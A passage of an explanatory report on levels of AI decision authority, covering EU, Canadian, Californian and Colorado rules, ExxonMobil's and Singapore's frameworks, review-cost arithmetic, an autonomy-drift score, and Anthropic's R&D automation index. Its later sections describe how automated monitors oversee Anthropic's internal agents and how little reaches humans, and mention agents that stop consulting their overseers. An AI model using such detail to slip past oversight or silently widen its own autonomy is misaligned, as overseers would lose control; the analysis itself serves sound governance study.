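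A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. No exemption is available if the system profiles people. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, which covers automated evaluation of personal aspects, including performance at work. A score that predicts how well someone will do a job closely fits that definition, so a system that produces one is high-risk even if the recruiter reads every application carefully and often disagrees with the score. The sorting version could probably use the exemption, because copying qualifications into a table doesn't evaluate anyone.

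Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where it is used. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

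These rules don't ban automated decisions outright or require a person to make each one. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Article 14 could allow a level 7 system, which acts and then informs someone, if that person can reverse the action in time. For hiring, Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply.

The manufacturer now has longer to prepare. Separate amendments to the AI Act, also part of the Omnibus package, passed on 29 June 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The duties for hiring systems would have started six days later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

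### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private companies. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a person to the process. The person's required role depends on how seriously the decision could affect people.

Departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have small, brief and reversible effects, while level IV decisions have very serious and irreversible ones. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. This official policy is close to a scale of decision authority, in which reversibility helps determine the most authority a system may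 have.

The questionnaire produces a percentage score, with scores up to 25% at level I, up to 50% at level II, and up to 75% at level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consultation and data checks, may deduct 15% from its result. A hiring system with a raw score of 54% would start at level III, but the deduction would lower it to level II and could therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the precautions prevent errors better than a reviewer would, but the questionnaire mostly records which precautions exist and does not measure how many errors they prevent.

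### California's law on dismissals

In 2026 California passed the first US state law of its kind, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). It became law on 30 September and takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. If the person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data involved. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

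The law does not define "primarily", but it shifts part of the burden of proof from employees to employers. In a case about the review requirement, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The corroboration rule lets the reviewer use other evidence, such as work products or witness interviews, but its weakness is that it also lets her use the data that produced the output. Suppose a faulty clock records a buyer as absent for three shifts, and software recommends dismissing him. A reviewer who checks the clock's records will find three absences and confirm the recommendation. She would discover the mistake only if she asked his supervisor.

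The law would not help the manufacturer's applicants, because it does not cover hiring. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that covered hiring. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even the most innocuous tools. Applicants are partly protected by California's anti-discrimination rules on automated employment systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). State privacy rules also cover automated hiring decisions, but they exclude systems whose outputs a person meaningfully reviews.

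### Colorado's change of test

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then delayed it and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law would have applied when an AI output was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. An output qualified if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law does not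 cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person.

The new test is narrower because it is no longer enough that a tool could change the outcome, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. If an applicant scores 41 but the recruiter would have rejected her anyway for lack of experience, the old law would have covered her case. Under the new law, the manufacturer could argue that the score made no difference. She would find this hard to contest because the best evidence is what the recruiter was thinking.

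Colorado allows automated rejections, but an employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must also explain the system's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and provide "meaningful human review". Under the law's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and have access to the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's answer.

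However, the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 140 rejected applicants asked for one and each review took 15 minutes, the manufacturer would need 35 hours. It might argue that this is unreasonable for a junior post, but that argument would be weak if it had saved more than 35 hours by not reading the applications. The state's attorney general is due to issue rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

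### One hiring score under each test

The table applies each test to the manufacturer's three versions, as if the company were in the relevant place or, for Canada, were a federal department.

| Test | Sorting | Weighing | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Probably not covered, if the recruiter can and does depart from the score | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
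| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably exempt | High-risk | High-risk |
| Canada's directive | Possibly covered, because assisting is enough | Covered, with duties set by the impact level | Allowed at levels I and II, prohibited at III and IV |
| California's dismissal law, from July 2027 | Not covered, because this is hiring | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's privacy rules | Not covered | Not covered, if the review is meaningful | Covered |
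| Colorado's repealed law | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Not covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome | Covered, with notice and a right to ask for review |

The legal tests differ most over weighing, where software evaluates people and a person decides. The AI Act regulates it because the software evaluates people, whatever the recruiter does. Article 22 and California's privacy rules do not cover it because a person decides. Colorado's new law has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, but ZwillGen suggests that a company might avoid the law if someone checks every output and the information behind it and judges independently.

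If the manufacturer hired the buyer and later used a similar score to decide whether to dismiss him, California's dismissal law would apply. It would prohibit a cut-off, and it would require corroboration if the score were the main basis for the decision.

Some of these laws therefore give a company that wants to avoid regulation a reason to add a human reviewer, while others do not. Whether adding one is good depends on what the reviewer achieves.

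### Green's case against required oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The error rates of people reviewing AI advice partly support his conclusion.

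He also argues, more distinctively, that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system seem acceptable. A government might refuse to let an unreliable algorithm decide who gets a benefit, then permit the same algorithm on condition that an official checks it. If the official cannot catch its mistakes, the government has permitted the algorithm because of a check that protects nobody. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, and the people who built or bought the algorithm are harder to hold accountable.

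Suppose the manufacturer's score rejects 20 good applicants and the recruiter reinstates four of them. Her oversight has improved on the score alone. But if the company would not have dared to use the score without her, the result should be compared with that of a recruiter who reads the applications unaided. If that recruiter would have rejected only ten good applicants, the oversight requirement has led to six more being rejected.

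Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) partly answers Green's objection by listing roles for reviewers besides catching errors, such as giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and slowing a process down. A recruiter who finds no mistakes may still be able to tell an applicant why she was rejected. But the paper supports the rest of the objection, because it criticises lawmakers for adding a person without specifying that person's role and argues that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system.

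Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, proposes keeping human overseers without trusting them. Because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives, he borrows safeguards from democratic institutions, such as limited terms and outside scrutiny. This scrutiny could include tests with planted errors, which would supply some of the evidence that Green demands.

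Green's criticism applies most directly to laws under which human involvement removes other duties, such as California's privacy rules. It has less force against the AI Act, because providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, regardless of human review. Colorado tries to address the same concern through a definition that bars defaulting to the machine's answer, but this ban will be hard to enforce from approval records alone.

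### Liability that follows autonomy

These laws mostly set duties in advance. Who should pay when an AI system causes harm is a separate question. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder et al., 2025), published by the European think tank Interface, proposes that liability should depend partly on how autonomous an AI agent is. A user who directs each step can prevent mistakes and can fairly be held liable for them. As the agent takes over more steps, the user loses that control, and more of the liability should move to the companies that develop and supply the agent.

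The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a model for separating assisting from deciding. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a government-authorised company is responsible for whether it drives safely. The person becomes responsible again after the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so.

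In hiring, this would leave the manufacturer mainly responsible for a tool that only scores applicants. The developer would bear more of the liability for an agent that advertises the job, questions candidates and sends rejections by itself. Most existing rules do not vary with a system's autonomy. The UN's model law on automated contracts attributes a system's actions to its user, however independently the system acts. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, make software developers liable for defects whatever the product's autonomy. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not missing out on a job.

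The advantage of a graduated rule is that it makes whoever can best prevent the harm pay for it. But agents are less uniform than cars. The government can authorise a car to drive itself on certain roads, whereas a company that buys an agent can later give it new tools, a different goal and access to the company's email. Each change affects both the agent's autonomy and how much the developer could have foreseen. The employer also remains responsible for choices that no developer controls, such as telling the agent to prefer candidates who will accept low pay.

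Developers would also have a reason to make their agents look less autonomous. If a user's approval lowered the developer's liability, a developer could add an approval button and sell the agent to companies that process thousands of job applications a day. The agent would count as a recommender, and a recruiter with seconds for each application would take the blame for the agent's mistakes. To prevent this, courts would have to judge the agent's level by how people use it, as the CJEU did when it asked how strongly lenders relied on SCHUFA's scores.

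## How an organisation decides which level to allow

None of the laws in the previous section specifies how much authority the manufacturer should give its ordering system, so the company has to decide for itself. Zheng and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, makes this decision. Their method extends a review process that ExxonMobil had already used for two years, which included risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard that tracks AI projects.

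### ExxonMobil's two scales

ExxonMobil rates what an AI system can do from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do from A1 to A5. The permission level cannot be higher than the capability level, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the system may do (A) | The person's role | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Carry out one task when someone calls it | Hands on: does the work, with the system as a tool | One wrong result, which the person corrects |
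| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions, like an assistant | Analyse and recommend, but take no action | Instructions on: asks, decides and acts | Bad advice, which may lead to a bad decision |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a set task, like a junior operator | Act, if a person approves the action, can reverse it or has a way to limit the harm | Eyes on: supervises | An unwanted action |
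| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal, like a senior operator | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, even through irreversible actions | Mind on: sets the goal and handles exceptions | Harm from a badly designed goal or constraint |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes, like a plant manager | Make and carry out decisions under a policy | Mind off: sets the policy beforehand | Harm from a gap in policy or accountability |

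Where the manufacturer should look for mistakes depends on the last column. If its system misreads a price list at A2, the purchasing manager gets bad advice and may notice before she orders. At A3, the system may already have placed the order, and she has to cancel it. At A4, the system could read every price correctly and still fill the warehouse because nobody set a limit on stock. At A5, it might come to depend on one supplier because the policy did not cover this risk.

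Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay between A1 and A3. A system that recommends orders fits A2 if a clerk places the order, and A3 if the system sends it once a manager approves.

### From capability to permission

Reviewers first rate the capability of the whole system, including its tools and any agents that work together. They then ask whether the risk would be acceptable at a given permission level, considering the possible harm, whether someone could reverse it, who would answer for it and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If even A1, the lowest level, is too risky, the organisation does not deploy the system until someone has redesigned it.

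Suppose the manufacturer's system can plan purchases from a goal, which makes it C4. At A4, it could order custom parts that the supplier will not take back, and the company decides this is too risky. At A3, the manager would approve custom orders and could cancel standard ones within a day. The company accepts the remaining risk and allows A3.

The ceiling suits simple programs less well. The old stock program that reorders 500 units when stock falls to a fixed count hardly reasons, so it would probably rate C1 and could receive only A1. Yet it can safely order without supervision if demand is steady, because its behaviour is predictable.

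The company takes its definition of acceptable risk from its existing questionnaires. Another organisation could copy all ten levels and reach different decisions because it tolerates more risk.

### Two systems below their ceiling

In the first of ExxonMobil's two published examples, a system of AI agents repairs missing data on a platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps, one agent passes the work to others that locate the gaps, read the logs to find the cause and start a job to fill them. Each agent rates C3 on its own, but the system rates C4 because the agents together turn a goal into a series of steps.

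ExxonMobil limits it to level A3. A repair job that goes wrong can corrupt data that other systems use, or waste a lot of computing power. A supervisor therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The system also passes the user's identity on to each tool, limits how often agents can repeat a step, and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

A3 is reasonable for this work because people can check the repaired data against an independent source and can undo the repair. Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad repair can lower data quality without anyone noticing, so people need the check to know when to undo a repair. If engineers have already used the data for a month, restoring the original does not correct the decisions they based on it.

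The second system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 reports a year, including job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings. It searches databases, interprets drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It is rated C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only A2, so it advises while engineers make the decisions and act on them. Engineers can't undo the choice of a wrongly sized part once the part is down a well. They also have no independent source to check the system's conclusions against, and interpreting the reports often takes an engineer's experience.

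A2 protects the wells only if engineers catch bad advice. This is hard for them too when they have no independent answer to compare it with, although the system checks parts of its reasoning with fixed rules and physics calculations. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often engineers reject the system's findings. If engineers accept nearly all of them unchecked, the system has more authority in practice than its A2 rating suggests.

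An action that cannot be reversed needs a different precaution from one that nobody independently checks. If the manufacturer orders a custom mould, the manager can see the price at once but cannot cancel the order, so she should approve it beforehand. If the system edits supplier records, she can easily restore them but may not notice a mistake, so someone should regularly compare a sample of the records with the suppliers' own documents.

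### Judging the risk

Singapore has published more detailed guidance on judging the risk of AI agents. The country's digital ministry announced the first version, whose recommendations are voluntary, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the June update, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026).

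The guidance separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. Severity depends partly on how much error the work can tolerate, which data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether someone can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, exposure to untrusted content and the agent's autonomy. Autonomy matters because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Since changing the level changes the risk, a company needs to assess the risk for each level it considers.

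*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and IMDA both separate an agent's autonomy from what its tools let it do. The manufacturer could therefore make its system safer either by requiring the manager's approval before the system changes a supplier's bank details or by removing the system's access to bank details. Removing access is more reliable because it does not depend on the manager's attention.

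One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a company that automates office work. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it, without an engineer |
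| 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

The system has no single level of authority. A reviewer audits a sample of the first tier biweekly. Dayos considers everything in that tier reversible, but this seems doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo the disclosure if someone has already read a salary file.

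The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, uses its levels to decide how much review a proposed agent needs. Agents with little independence go through a quick process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and the most independent go to the company's technical architects. MSD is also adding software that enforces its rules while agents run, and intends to have this in place before allowing the higher levels.

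### Controls that rise with autonomy

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), by the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes tying controls to levels. At level 1, a person approves each action, and at level 2, a person approves a whole plan. At level 3, the system acts within boundaries and escalates anything outside them. At level 4, people only monitor the system and deal with exceptions. Reavis considers level 5, at which a system can set its own goals, unsuitable for companies today.

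Each higher level would need more senior approval. A business owner could approve level 1, while level 2 might need a manager and the security team, and level 3 a formal review board. Level 4 would need an executive who accepts the risk in writing. Reviews would also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at level 1 to once a week at level 4. People would have to justify extra autonomy to someone with more to lose, though an executive with 40 requests to sign may not examine any of them closely.

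Reavis insists that software should enforce the boundaries, not just a written policy. He also warns that the risk depends on what the AI has authority over as well as on the level, because level 3 authority over payments is more dangerous than level 3 authority over changes that are easy to undo.

ExxonMobil chooses a level according to risk, while Reavis mostly starts from the level and uses it to choose controls. The manufacturer could use ExxonMobil's method to decide whether its system may send orders without approval, then Reavis's to choose the safeguards that decision requires. Reavis offers his scheme as a draft for discussion. He estimates that most organisations using AI agents have no formal levels, but he bases this on conversations and various industry surveys.

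### The cost of review and the cost of errors

The manufacturer can estimate whether approval is worth its cost. Suppose its system takes 1,000 actions a month and 1% of them are wrong. Each review costs 4 euros, and reviews catch 60% of errors.

| | No review | Review of every action |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of reviewing | 0 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Total cost if an error costs 500 euros | 5,000 euros | 6,000 euros |
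| Total cost if an error costs 5,000 euros | 50,000 euros | 24,000 euros |

At 500 euros per error, reviewing everything costs 1,000 euros more than it saves. At 5,000 euros, it saves 26,000 euros a month. In general, review is worthwhile if:

Error rate × share of errors caught × cost per error > cost of reviewing one action

If a review costs 4 euros, 1% of decisions contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of errors, review breaks even when an error costs about 667 euros (4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6)). This threshold depends heavily on the share of errors reviewers catch. If a tired reviewer catches only 20% at the same price, an error would have to cost more than 2,000 euros to justify the review.

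In most systems, errors in some actions cost much more than errors in others. Suppose an error costs 5,000 euros in 100 of the 1,000 actions and 500 euros in the other 900, and 1% of the actions in each group are wrong. The average monthly cost is 9,500 euros without review, 7,800 euros if the manager reviews everything, and 6,900 euros if she reviews only the 100 actions with the more expensive errors. This supports Dayos's approach of setting permission for each type of action.

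Being able to reverse an error lowers its cost only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a wrong order costs 500 euros to cancel promptly and 5,000 euros if nobody notices in time. If monitoring catches 80% of wrong orders in time, the average error costs 1,400 euros and prior review is still worthwhile. If it catches 98%, the average is 590 euros, just below the break-even point for prior review. The company could let the system order without approval, provided the monitoring itself is cheap enough.

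### Rare, very large losses

A very small chance of disaster can make review worth its cost. In the earlier case, ordinary errors cost 500 euros and review seemed too expensive. But suppose one action in 100,000 also leads to a loss of 10 million euros, for example because the system orders a weaker grade of metal and the manufacturer has to recall its products. This adds 100,000 euros to the expected monthly cost without review, or 40,000 euros with review if it catches 60% of these errors too. The total expected monthly cost is then 105,000 euros without review and 46,000 euros with it.

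The manufacturer would probably not learn this from its own records. In a year of 12,000 actions, there is an 89% chance that no such error occurs. The records would then show only small errors, and review would seem to waste 1,000 euros a month. At the usual 95% confidence level, 12,000 actions without such an error cannot rule out a rate as high as about one in 4,000. Yet with a possible loss of 10 million euros, review would pay for itself even if the true rate were only one in 5 million.

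An average also doesn't show whether the company could survive the loss. If losing 10 million euros would bankrupt it, review reduces the chance of bankruptcy in a year from about 11% to 5%, which may still be too high. A reviewer may also be worse at spotting a kind of error she has never seen. In such cases, making the action impossible is safer. For example, the ordering software could reject any metal grade that engineers have not approved. Dayos similarly keeps its agent away from security changes.

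### Raising and lowering a level

An organisation can change a system's permission without changing the system. Zheng and colleagues say that ExxonMobil's data-repair system could also run at A2, where it would propose repairs for people to carry out. An organisation could start there, move to A3 once it could dependably undo repairs, and return to A2 if conditions got worse, without reassessing the system's capability each time. Zheng and colleagues also suggest raising the level task by task, so the engineering assistant might reach A3 for a reversible task with a reliable automatic check and stay at A2 for the rest.

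The framework does not specify how much evidence a company needs before it raises a level. If the manufacturer checks 300 randomly chosen orders and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. This assumes that the checker notices every error. If she notices 60% of them, the same result shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. At 4 euros each, the checks would cost 1,200 euros, much less than reviewing every order for a month.

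Organisations can also widen a system's use in stages. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced AI coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks before it began to include developers from other agencies. Contractors were to get access later. The limits on the first stage meant that an early mistake could affect only a few systems.

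Organisations usually have to lower a level faster than they raise one. Reavis suggests that a system could drop automatically from level 3 to level 1 when monitoring detects unusual behaviour or during a security incident. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, does this for single commands. It must ask the user again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has permanently approved that type of command.

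Permission can also expire by default. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. If she does nothing, the agent has no authority to pay anyone.

Changes to a system can make its approved level unsuitable even if nothing has gone wrong. IMDA recommends a fresh review after events such as a model update, a new tool, a change in the law or a decline in performance. Small changes to instructions can get a lighter review, but a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one.

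A lower level works only if people can take over the extra work. If staff again had to approve every order from the manufacturer's system, its 1,000 monthly actions would mean about 50 reviews per working day, or two and a half hours at three minutes each. Staff may also have lost the skills this work requires, as Bainbridge warned.

### Detecting a change in autonomy

A system can become more independent without anyone raising its level. Trumpler and colleagues propose a score that would reveal this. It combines the share of tasks that the system creates for itself (the initiative rate) with the share on which it consults someone (the consultation rate):

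Autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and the company chooses them. Suppose the ordering system handles 200 tasks in a month, creates 120 of them itself and consults the manager on 50. With equal weights, its score is 0.675 (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75). If it consults her on only 10 the next month and the other figures stay the same, the score rises to 0.775. She could then check whether the orders were more routine or the system was failing to consult her when it should.

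The score can also stay the same when the system's behaviour changes. For example, a system that creates 180 of its 200 tasks and consults her on 110 also scores 0.675. The manufacturer should therefore watch both rates as well as the overall score. Neither rate measures how much harm the tasks could do, so the score cannot replace a risk review.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer game, a simulation in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer order stock from one another. They gave the AI agents five sets of instructions based on the user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from letting the user drive every decision to working without any input. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were high and the average was 0.83. Instructions alone may therefore be a poor way to keep a system at a low level. The simulated user also approved every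 request, so the experiment could not show whether consulting a person prevents mistakes.

### Open questions about the method

It is unclear whether two reviewers would give the same system the same level. Zheng and colleagues leave this question for future work, and some of their boundaries require judgment. For example, a market forecast is C1 if it uses only past figures, but C2 if the system also reasons about market sentiment and knowledge of the business. Reviewers could also disagree about whether a data repair is reversible if its effects might spread unnoticed.

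A company could test how consistently it assigns levels by having two teams rate the same 50 systems separately. The percentage of systems they rate the same would overstate their consistency, because some ratings would match by chance. If each team randomly put 20% of systems at A1, 50% at A2 and 30% at A3, they would still agree on about 38%.

There is also little evidence that companies lower an AI's level after trouble. ExxonMobil's framework allows it, but the paper reports no case of the company doing so. ExxonMobil's plans for the engineering assistant, Dayos's plans for its third tier and GovTech's rollout all involve giving agents more freedom. A manager who has moved her reviewers to other work may be reluctant to ask for them back, which is a reason to agree on the conditions for lowering a level before raising it.

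The ExxonMobil and Singapore cases also don't show whether systems with assigned levels cause less harm than similar systems without them. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure doesn't measure how many requests its agent got wrong. A simple comparison between companies could mislead, because those that classify their systems may be more careful in other ways. A fairer test would introduce levels in some departments before others and count errors, losses and near misses in both groups.

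## Scales used to measure progress in automation

Many scales, often called maturity models, measure how much of its work an organisation has already automated. A low score tends to look like slow progress, and managers set targets for raising it. ExxonMobil's ratings, such as A2 and A3, instead set the most that a system may do, so a system that stays at A2 may be where the company wants it.

An organisation's rating on a maturity scale can change while its AI system's level of authority stays the same, and vice versa. Suppose a manufacturer lets its system send orders of up to 10,000 euros and requires approval for larger ones. If the factory starts buying in smaller batches, the share of orders sent without approval could rise from 60% to 80% in a year. A maturity report would show a big advance, although the company has given the system no new authority.

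### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides an AI laboratory's work into more than sixty tasks, much as the US government's O\*NET database does for about 1,000 ordinary jobs. It rates each task from 0 to 5. The last column below applies the levels to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works.

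| Level | How the work is divided | Testing a training method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | She does everything herself |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | It reminds her how a command works |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | It suggests code as she writes the test |
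| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | It writes the code for each step she specifies |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | She asks whether the method helps, and it designs the test, runs it and writes up the result for her approval |
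| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It notices a weakness in training, tests a remedy and adopts it |

A person still chooses what to ask for and approves what comes back, so "leads" is a weaker claim than it sounds. At level 4, Claude is an executor while it does the work and a recommender when it hands over the result. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports the same figure, but the word "drives" in its headline could suggest that Claude decides where the research is going.

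Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The same article reports that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. That figure includes the 26%, so Claude collaborates without leading, which is level 3, on roughly two-thirds of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

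### How reliable the 26% is

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. It acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Even a fairly good rater could distort the figure. Suppose Claude leads 20% of the work, and the rater recognises 90% of that but mistakes 10% of the remaining work for level 4. The index would then show 26% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). Judging by the February figure, the rater probably made this mistake far less often then, since a 10% error rate would have produced a figure of about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. But much of the work in August may have been close to the boundary between levels 3 and 4, where the rater is more likely to make mistakes.

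A change in the mix of work can also raise Claude's measured share. Suppose that in February a team did 100 pieces of work and Claude led one of them. By August, people still do the other 99, but Claude leads its original piece plus 34 small experiments that nobody would previously have had time for. If every piece counts equally, Claude's share is now 35 out of 134, or 26%, although no one has handed over any existing work. Written records also leave out conversations, such as one in which two researchers agree to drop an idea. People probably do most of that work, so leaving it out would make Claude's share look larger.

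Asking staff would not necessarily be more accurate. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about using its models. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. People can also misjudge their own work. In METR's trial with AI tools from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

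A company has conflicting incentives when it rates its own progress in automation. A high figure helps Anthropic sell Claude and supports its argument that governments should pay attention, but it could also lead to stricter regulation. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias simply by assuming the true figure is lower.

### What supervision means at level 4

Levels 4 and 5 differ in whether a person really supervises. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitoring does most of the checking. One monitor examines every action before it happens. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000.

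A second monitor reads records of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 records for further automated review, and about 50 high-priority cases reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 records are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore see at most about one record in a million this way.

Researchers also supervise the agents they start, so this is not the only human check, and most of the records are presumably routine. But the index assigns work to level 4 partly because a person approves the output. If a researcher approves a result because the automated checks found nothing wrong, she has formal authority over it, but Claude has much of the real authority. Anthropic could show how often this happens by publishing the share of level 4 work that people change or reject, along with the results of tests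 using planted errors.

### From a share of work to a speed

The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of people's time, and Claude now leads 26 hours' worth and collaborates on 64. If those 26 hours disappeared and nothing else changed, the project would take 74 hours, making it only 1.35 times as fast. If the 64 hours of shared work also took people half as long, the total would fall to 42 hours, making the project 2.4 times as fast. The shared work at level 3 could therefore matter more to Anthropic's pace than the headline 26%.

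METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and adds that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

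This is better evidence than a self-rating, because outsiders reached the conclusion and it concerns results. It is still hard to check: Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which is consistent with the index, where no work is rated level 5.

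Measures like these can affect what a company allows. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its safety policy. When a safety policy refers to the pace of research, an error in measuring that pace can bring in precautions too late or too early.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

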